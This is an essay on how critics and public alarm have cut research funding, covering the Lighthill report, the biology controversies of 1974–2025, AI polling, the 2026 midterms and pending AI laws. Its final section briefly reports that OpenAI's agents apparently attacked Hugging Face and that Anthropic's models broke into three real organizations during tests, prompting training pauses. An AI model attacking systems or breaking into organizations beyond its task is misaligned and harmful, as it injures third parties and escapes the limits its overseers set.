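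Lighthill also predicted that over the next 25 years AI would break up into specialties, each tied to its own application. That fairly describes the field in the 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, was built for that one game and contained a lot of human chess knowledge. But Lighthill had also said that reading handwriting seemed completely out of reach, and by then banks were using neural networks designed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories to read handwritten checks.

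Lighthill sensibly refused to make predictions beyond 2000, since the general-purpose approach began to succeed after that. The systems that now translate, write and program learn from enormous amounts of text, with far less hand-coded knowledge than he thought necessary. During the argument over his report, Geoffrey Hinton was a student at Edinburgh, working on neural networks under Longuet-Higgins. Hardly any AI researchers saw that this work would matter, and Lighthill was unlikely to see it as an outsider with two months for the report.

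ALPAC was more careful in its predictions than its reputation suggests. It said there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, but it also quoted Victor Yngve, who ran the project at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

It is hard to say how much the cuts delayed progress. Lam says that how AI would have fared without Lighthill cannot be tested. Computers in the 1970s were far too slow for today's methods, so more money for Edinburgh's robots would not have produced modern chatbots by 1985. Machine translation is a better comparison, because research continued in Europe and Japan but mostly stopped in the United States. Hutchins thinks the United States fell behind as a result and took two decades to start catching up.

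### Useless or dangerous

None of these critics said that AI was a threat. Lighthill came no closer than mentioning Frankenstein while he wondered why men enjoy building robots so much. Some people did worry about it at the time. In June 1972, the month before Lighthill dated his report, ten men from AI research and industry met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the dangers machine intelligence might pose to humanity. One of them was Michie, who lost the most from Lighthill's report.

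The two complaints give a funder different reasons to act. An agency that believes translation software is useless can save money by canceling it, and loses nothing. An agency that believes AI could be powerful enough to be dangerous might want strict rules, but it might also want to build the technology before a rival does, as the British did when they became worried about Japan. A program that suddenly works well also weakens the complaint that AI doesn't work, while strengthening the complaint that it could be dangerous.

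Lighthill and ALPAC had influence because a funder had asked for their opinion, already doubted the spending, and controlled most of the money. Neither Dreyfus nor Weizenbaum was in that position. It would be much harder for a critic to reach today because private investors now pay for most of the work on frontier models.

McCarthy therefore had good evidence in 1976 that an unfavorable report could cost researchers their grants, but very little that a frightening book could. The best support for his fear was the Mansfield Amendment, which showed that senators would restrict research for political reasons, regardless of its quality. But they objected to the Pentagon's role in science, and AI was only one of many fields that lost money as a result.

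## When public controversy restricted other sciences

The critics who caused AI research to lose funding in the 1960s and 1970s thought it was useless, so that history is a poor guide to what happens when people find research frightening or morally wrong. Biologists have far more experience of those objections. For each of the five cases below, there is some record of what research the controversy stopped, and for one of them economists estimated how much research the United States lost.

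### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told people on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about an experiment she was planning with Paul Berg, a molecular biologist. They meant to join a monkey virus to a virus that infects bacteria and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, who was there, worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, and he phoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found ways to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards better.

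According to Cook-Deegan in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, scientists all complied with the ban, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975 Berg and his colleagues invited about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, to the Asilomar conference center in California to agree on safety rules. On the day the meeting ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the draft rules on an interim basis. After about seven months, scientists had largely replaced the ban with safety rules, and hardly anyone outside biology had had a say in them.

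Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing for June 23, 1976, the day the NIH issued its full guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that high school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land". Two weeks later, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on such experiments.

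The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* says the restriction covered all recombinant DNA research, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written that year, says it covered only experiments at P3 and P4. The second account is more credible because Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, had campaigned against the laboratory and had no reason to understate what it had won.

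The council also asked for a review board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists. He wrote that the city had the problem because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. So he appointed eight residents, including a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital board, a public health nurse and a former mayor. The city's health commissioner and a specialist in infectious diseases also served, so the board had some expert members.

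The board met twice a week that autumn and heard from Harvard and MIT scientists. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* describes a peevish Vellucci failing to get another 90 days and settling for 30, while George Wald, a Nobel-winning Harvard biologist, calmly explained why he still opposed the work. On February 7 all nine councilors voted for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977). It made the NIH guidelines binding in the city and also required laboratories to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to monitor whether any had survived in workers' intestines. The city banned the most hazardous class of experiments, and violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

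The pause had lasted seven months, and at least one scientist left because of it. Tom Maniatis had just become an assistant professor at Harvard, but he never moved into his laboratory there and went to Cold Spring Harbor instead. According to Harvard MCB's profile *Tom Maniatis*, he and his colleagues there made the first full-length copy of a mammalian gene from its RNA. When he read that Cambridge had extended the moratorium, he accepted a job at Caltech, where he probably had the most productive years of his career. Harvard lost him for several years, but his research continued. The same profile says he came back when the city lifted the moratorium "a few years later". That can't be right, because the pause ended in early 1977 and he stayed at Caltech until 1981, so something else must have kept him there.

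The federal rules also caused problems. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH's director had not yet certified. He hadn't understood the difference. According to the university, whose account a judge later doubted in part, he destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was technically inferior and, as Cook-Deegan notes, less safe. The laboratory still announced its success that May, so the delay was only weeks.

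Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, and some scholars partly credit the ordinance. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call it the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country and argue that it created an unexpectedly friendly setting for business. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* explains that lenders and property developers wanted to know that laboratories would still be legal in ten years, and settled rules gave them some assurance. In 1981 the city extended its rules to private firms. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that Biogen, which was planning to move in, had said it would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines.

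This is good evidence that strict rules don't always drive an industry away, but weak evidence that they attract one, because Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* lists other places where citizens worked out local rules, including San Diego, which also became a major center of biotechnology, and Bloomington, Indiana, which did not.

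### Embryonic stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that already existed. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them means destroying an embryo, which many religious conservatives consider wrong. Many scientists saw the policy as a restriction, but it also opened the first clear route to federal money for the field, because the Clinton administration had invited applications without making a grant. The policy still allowed private and state funding for research on any cell line.

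Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to estimate how the policy affected American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the NIH had drawn up in June 2001, and separately counted the American and foreign papers that cited them each year. A falling American share would not prove much by itself, because other countries were catching up in many sciences, so they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields took off in 1998 after breakthroughs in the United States, and scientists thought both were very important, but Bush's policy affected only stem cell research.

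Suppose that before 2001 American and foreign scientists published equal numbers of follow-up papers in both fields. If Americans later publish 100 papers on RNA interference for every 100 foreign ones, but only 60 on stem cells, the shortfall is 40%. The real calculation also adjusts for the age of each paper and for large differences in how often papers are cited.

Furman and colleagues estimated the overall shortfall at 35 to 40%. It was worst in 2002 and 2003, at nearly 59%, and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a shortfall, although with so few core papers they might have missed a modest one.

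The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to Bush's policy. American output was already about 51% below the expected level in 2001, and the economists say a project takes six months to a year to reach print, so nearly every paper published that year must have come from work that began before Bush announced the policy. The economists suggest that the disputed election of 2000 made scientists nervous about the field's future, and they concede that they can't separate the effect of that uncertainty from that of the policy. If they are right, a good part of the decline came from not knowing what the rules would be.

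Their method could also count new work as a loss. Someone who gave up on the older cells and invented a completely different approach might not cite any of the 16 papers.

Output at the 25 leading American research universities fell by about 33% on average and then recovered almost completely, while output at other American institutions fell by 46% and recovered only in part. Harvard's stem cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and it kept the work they funded physically separate from anything the government paid for, as the policy required. Less wealthy universities couldn't easily do this. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that even Fred Gage, a leading researcher at the Salk Institute, said he was limiting his effort in the field because of the trouble involved. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign partners held up well after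 2001, which suggests that some scientists got around the policy by working with people it didn't cover.

The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the limits increased funding, because states, companies and philanthropists stepped in. California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, but Furman and colleagues found that little state money had reached laboratories by the time the recovery began, so private donors and foreign partners probably contributed more to it. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

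### Grants that survived

NIH grants for research on sex and drug use caused controversy in 2003, but no rule prohibited the research. In July, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior, and lost by two votes. In October, congressional staff sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, then apologized and said they had sent it by mistake. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said the list was its own. The NIH reviewed every study on the list, defended them all and withdrew no money.

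Joanna Kempner, a sociologist at Rutgers, examined whether the affair had changed what these researchers studied. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), she interviewed 30 of them and surveyed all 162 whose grants the critics had named, of whom 82 replied. About half (51%) said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from their applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk,'" one explained. NIH staff often recommended such changes themselves.

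Kempner writes in her abstract that a quarter of the researchers dropped whole topics, but in her results that 24% includes about 7% who redesigned studies to make them less sensitive, for instance by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single gay people. The other 17%, about 14 people, dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four of the 82 researchers changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left the country and another who left academic research.

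Researchers who felt intimidated may have been more likely to answer Kempner's survey. If none of the 80 who didn't reply had dropped a project, the share who did would be about 9% of the 162 researchers. Kempner also had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been attacked, and scientists often drop projects for other reasons. However, the survey could also have missed some of the effect, because it covered only people who already had grants and not students who saw the controversy and chose another subject.

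*Coping with an antagonistic climate* reports similar results from interviews in Sweden. Researchers described delaying publication because they expected a backlash. One, however, thought scientists should be happy when people deny their findings, because it shows the work is relevant.

The researchers Kempner studied had reason to be cautious. None of them lost a grant, but they had come within two votes of losing one, and in 2025 the NIH did cancel many grants for research on the health of gay and transgender people.

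### Genetically modified crops

European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops has lasted longer than any of these restrictions. American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against GM food, many shoppers dreaded it as Paul Slovic's students had dreaded nuclear power, and supermarkets stopped selling it. Several governments then refused to support new approvals, and the European Union authorized no new GM crop from October 1998 to May 2004.

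Researchers could still apply to plant experimental plots, but they needed a permit for each trial, and officials published the locations, so protesters knew where to go. In 1999 British police arrested the head of Greenpeace UK, Lord Melchett, and 27 others for tearing up GM maize in Norfolk. A jury cleared them of criminal damage the next year.

A 2003 review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that applications for GM field trials in the EU had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. About 40% of the companies, universities and institutes that answered its survey had canceled a GM project in the previous four years. Among companies alone, the figure was about 60%. Respondents mostly blamed unclear law and an uncertain market, which suggests that shoppers discouraged research as much as regulators did. The review had no comparison field like Furman and colleagues',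 and some of the projects would have failed anyway. But American regulators approved a record number of field releases in 2002, nearly 1,200, so scientists had not lost interest in the technology.

Much of the work left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that too few European consumers, farmers and politicians accepted the products. EU negotiators did not agree to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants until December 2025, more than 25 years after the approvals stopped.

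### Gain-of-function virology

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes to learn which changes would make it more dangerous to people. In 2011, two teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

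Critics within science did much to bring about the next pause. In July 2014, after a US government laboratory potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, a group that included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for limits on experiments that create potential pandemic viruses. Hundreds of researchers signed its statement, while others, including many virologists, signed a rival one defending the work. In October the White House stopped funding gain-of-function studies of influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

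The government's pause halted 21 projects. The NIH later exempted ten, including some that were adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that researchers could test treatments. The other eleven waited until December 2017, when the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals one by one. In 2019, the two bird flu teams got permission to resume their work. Nobody seems to have estimated how many papers or vaccines were lost, and with so few projects, an estimate like the one for stem cells would be very uncertain.

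Covid revived the dispute, because many people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it did. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order ending federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. The order also suspended support for such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The NIH then suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The government missed its September deadline for the policy.

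| Case | Who objected | What stopped | Known effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists | Certain experiments, voluntarily | No known breaches | Federal rules after about seven months |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976 | City councilors, some scientists | P3 and P4 experiments | At least one scientist left | Work resumed under conditions after seven months |
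| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Religious conservatives | Federal money for work on new cell lines | US output 35–40% below the expected level | Near-complete recovery at leading universities by 2007 |
| NIH grants on sex and drugs, 2003 | Members of Congress, a lobbying group | Nothing officially | 51% of those who replied changed wording, 17% dropped studies | Not measured after 2006 |
| GM crops in Europe, 1998 | Campaigners, shoppers, governments | New approvals | Field-trial applications down by about three-quarters | Some work moved to the US; EU agreed to relax some rules in 2025 |
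| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Epidemiologists and other scientists | Federal money for some virus studies | 21 projects halted, 10 later exempted | Pause lifted in 2017; new suspension in 2025 |

### How an objection becomes a restriction

Public anger stopped this research only when the objection reached someone who could withhold money, a permit or a place to work. James Lighthill's report had similarly reached a council that already doubted its spending on AI. Cambridge's councilors had power over what happened inside the city limits, Bush controlled the NIH's budget for stem cells, and European governments could vote against approvals. Little happened when objectors couldn't win over such a body. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA over a few years, but Congress passed none of them. In Kempner's survey, researchers sometimes restricted their own work because they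 thought a funder might act, even when it hadn't.

Objectors also tend to win most easily where there is the least research to restrict. Louisiana banned all use or destruction of embryos for research, but it had few scientists who were about to build on the discovery. Most states with strong biology departments offered funding instead.

In these cases, the threat to research came from alarmed scientists as well as from outsiders. The objections to embryo research and to studies of sex came mostly from outsiders. But molecular biologists first raised the alarm over recombinant DNA, scientists pushed for the 2014 pause, and a Nobel laureate argued in Cambridge City Hall against his own university's plans. Sullivan appointed ordinary citizens because the experts had split, and the citizens let the work go ahead, which a panel chosen from the alarmed experts would probably not have done.

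Researchers who lost funding or a place to work often found another, but some could not. Harvard could raise $50 million from donors, but a biologist at a state university with a single NIH grant probably could not. National totals, which had nearly recovered by 2007, leave out the people who gave up in 2002.

Private money can also take research out of public view. The NIH has never been able to fund research on in vitro fertilization (IVF) freely, and after 1980 it couldn't fund any, because its rules required approval from an ethics board that no longer existed. Opponents wanted less IVF research, but it continued, paid for by patients' fees and donations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had given up its most direct way of preventing bad practice in the field. Cook-Deegan goes further and says that by refusing to fund the research, the government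 lost the ability even to monitor it.

### Whether anything was lost

Furman and colleagues measured how many papers Americans did not write, and the Joint Research Centre counted trials that companies did not plant. Neither tried to measure any harm the restrictions prevented. If a restriction prevented a pandemic, a study that counts papers would record only the lost papers. Neither figure therefore shows by itself that a restriction was a mistake.

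The epidemics feared from recombinant DNA never came, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. The precautions were still reasonable, because Berg and his colleagues could not have known in 1974 that no epidemics would follow, and the pause to consider the risks lasted only seven months. Europe's restrictions on GM crops are harder to defend. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. By then, the restrictions had lasted for most of two decades.

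Virus research is different because viruses do escape from laboratories. A strain of flu that spread around the world from 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s. Flu viruses normally change a lot in twenty years, so many scientists think this one had been kept frozen and was released by a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. To take invented numbers, if one of the eleven projects that stayed on hold until 2017 had a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill ten million people, stopping it saved a thousand lives on average. Nobody agrees on the real numbers, but a list of delayed papers can't show whether the pause was worthwhile, because it leaves out any deaths the pause prevented.

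People objected to stem cell research because it destroyed embryos, not because they thought it was dangerous. Someone who believes that destroying an embryo is wrong won't change their mind on hearing that the policy reduced American output in the field by 35 to 40%, and might see the drop as proof that the policy worked.

### Where AI differs

Bush could hold back stem cell research because so many biologists depended on the NIH. Companies pay for most work on frontier models, so a similar funding ban would barely affect them. It would mainly hurt university researchers, including those who study how to make AI safe. If alarm about AI has produced anything like the self-censorship that Kempner found, academics who depend on grants are the most likely to show it.

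AI companies are more exposed to local restrictions than gene-splicing researchers were, because a town council can refuse a data center more easily than Cambridge could police what Harvard's biologists did at their benches. Maniatis could do leading work in a former kitchen because gene splicing needed only ordinary laboratory equipment. Training a frontier model takes a huge building full of specialized chips and as much electricity as a city might use, so the company needs planning permission and a power connection. Cambridge's 1981 vote showed that local rules about a site apply to private firms as well as to universities.

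A town's refusal would not necessarily reduce AI research, because a company can usually choose another town before it has built anything. National governments can do more. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips through a permit system that has no real equivalent for stem cells. But once a company has released a trained model for anyone to download, closing the building where it was trained won't remove the copies people already have.

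## What public fear has done to AI research and regulation since 2023

Public controversy held back stem cell research and GM crops once it influenced people who controlled funding or permits. Fear of AI can hold back research in the same way only if warnings change public opinion, public opinion changes what lawmakers do, and the new laws stop work that researchers would otherwise have done. Pollsters and political scientists have studied the first step, and the American midterm elections of November 2026 provide some evidence about the second. Hardly anyone has studied the third, although it is the one AI developers complain about.

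### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to the pollster's own report (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

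Much of the public support for regulating AI predates Jacob Coxon's thread. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support rose by only six points between the two polls, although the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and a national fight over data centers all happened in that time. Earlier warnings may have contributed to the 60%, but so may deepfakes and worries about jobs.

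British opinion looks similar. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey.

Extinction is some way down the list of what people fear. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans in October 2026 how high they thought various risks were, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share who answered "high":

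| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can't make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the country is seriously worried about extinction, which is a large share, but a politician looking for votes would do better to talk about hacking or jobs. A Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll mentioned *Terminator*, but said his first concern was self-driving trucks running on the interstate all night.

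Some campaigners have drawn the same conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote ten months before Coxon's viral post and might make the claim less strongly now, though a viral post is not sustained mobilization.

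### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Many critics of extinction talk have a different fear from John McCarthy's. They think it distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Two used only Americans, and half the participants in the other were British.

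One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

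The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose by 0.18 in the first experiment, though they should have fallen if attention to one danger reduced attention to the other.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check their earlier results, and found a rating 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Their figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for that result, so the headlines may have lowered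 the rating slightly, but probably not by as much as 0.42.

This is good evidence of what people say worries them a few minutes after reading the news. But the critics were at least as concerned about lawmakers, who have less attention to spare. Readers can worry about both superintelligence and hiring software, but a committee has less time for one if it spends more on the other.

Concern about extinction has not displaced other subjects from the AI bills waiting for the next Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers data centers, workers' welfare, civil rights and cybersecurity as well as proposals to ban superintelligence. The list is only a rough guide to Congress's priorities, because it doesn't show which bills members will spend time on.

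In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, and in May 2026 it replaced that law with a weaker one that relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes lawsuits against the original law by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk has warned about extinction for years, but nothing suggests that this was why his company sued, so Colorado's change supports the critics less than it first seems to.

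### What gets a lawmaker's attention

People who say that alarm leads to bad laws often assume that legislators respond to frightening stories and ignore facts. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue, tested something close to this assumption in an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). They and an AI think tank emailed webinar invitations to the offices of nearly all US state legislators (more than 7,300).

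*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which Schiff and Schiff sent legislators one of six versions of an email, chosen at random. Some legislators got a story, some got facts from experts, and some got only background on the think tank. In each group, the email stressed either technological competition or ethics. The paper gives the example of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on a link, signed up for a webinar or attended it.

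Emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% relative to the background email, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Emails that emphasized ethics did as well as those that emphasized competition. Legislators responded more in states that had not yet passed AI laws and in states with well-staffed legislatures.

People who build AI could take this as confirmation that a story with no technical content works as well as the facts, but the result also suggests that facts can reach lawmakers. Clicking on a link is also weak evidence of how a lawmaker would vote on a bill. The experiment took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Its stories covered subjects such as a wrongful arrest and rivalry with China, and nobody has run the same test with stories about extinction.

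The public had little role in AI policy in those years. Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, found that experts mostly set the agenda, despite many calls for public participation. That would be unusual for a subject voters care about. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), which summarizes research on state politics in general, says that legislators respond to their constituents and to national politicians, and especially to politically engaged partisans. By the fall of 2026, voters had come to care about AI.

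### The midterms

Congress did very little about AI before the November 2026 election. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). On November 3, Democrats won both houses, by at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

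Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't show how many of these voters feared superintelligence and how many were concerned about higher electricity bills. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms, so Democrats would probably have gained some seats even if AI had not been an issue.

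Two groups funded largely by people in the technology industry fought over regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and received money from Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light rules and received money from Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. Leading the Future's success rate was higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

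The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and will now sit in the House. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. A state legislator considering an AI bill could draw a lesson from either result.

In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus. Passing a law is much harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, could still veto the bill. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

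### What the rules apply to

A rule can apply to research itself, to training a model, to releasing it, or to the data center. People often call all of these "regulating AI", but a limit on training could end a research project that a rule on release might barely affect.

SB 1047 would have applied to both training and release, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't limit what they train.

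The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company may still have to notify the European Commission before it finishes training a general-purpose model, because notice is due within two weeks of learning that the model will cross a certain computing threshold. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so the alarm that followed ChatGPT can't explain most of it. In July 2026, as that alarm grew, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

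New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train very large models, and it requires safety plans and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 exempted universities doing academic research. Illinois has taken up frontier AI separately in SB 315, and companies complain that they will have to follow different rules in different states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the industry's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Those 131 laws would have to be sorted by what they apply to before the count could show any effect on research.

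The federal government has mostly moved away from regulating AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it. TVW mentions another voluntary arrangement, under which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

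Some pending bills would go much further. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bernie Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar have proposed pausing all advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. If Congress passed that proposal, it would restrict research as McCarthy feared fifty years ago, at least for the largest models.

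| Measure | What it applies to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Training and release | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Mainly products and released models | In force in stages, some duties postponed |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers' safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls and audits | Voluntary |
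| Texas's pause on grid approvals | Data-center sites | Began in August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety duties, with emergency power over training and use | Pending, under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development and release | Pending |

A university researcher could read through all the measures in this table that have taken effect without finding one that forbids a topic.

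### How much money, and for what

Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies plan to increase capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. This money pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, most of which companies can use to serve customers, although some of the chips will run experiments. The increase therefore doesn't measure research funding, but it does show that fear has not driven away the people who finance AI.

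Public research budgets are tiny compared with what the four firms plan to spend on equipment. The US National Science Foundation has put its spending on AI research at more than $700 million a year, about a thousandth of the firms' planned total. James Lighthill could damage British AI because one council paid for most of it, but a government that wanted to cut off the field's funding today would control very little of the money.

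Total funding has therefore grown enormously during three years of public alarm, though alarm may still have slowed that growth. If the four firms would otherwise have raised their spending by 90% in 2026 instead of the planned 77%, alarm would have reduced it by about $54 billion, and nobody would notice the reduction from the totals.

The effect on which research gets funded is easier to find. In April 2023, a month after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and looks for ways to make them safer. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research by outside researchers. Ministers also wanted Britain to develop its own AI capabilities, so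 fear was not the only reason for the first £100 million, but the government probably would not have built such an institute if nobody had been worried.

People as well as money have moved into AI safety research. At a picnic held by AI safety organizers in San Francisco, a Marketplace reporter met an engineer who had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 to take a safety fellowship at a third of the salary. Whether people welcome such a move or see it as harm to useful work depends on whether they think the danger is real, and counting researchers or money can't settle who is right.

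### Training runs

The most visible interruptions to frontier research came from the companies themselves, after their systems caused trouble. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It then paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28.

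Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. On August 31, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies announced these pauses before Coxon posted on September 8, so he can't have caused them.

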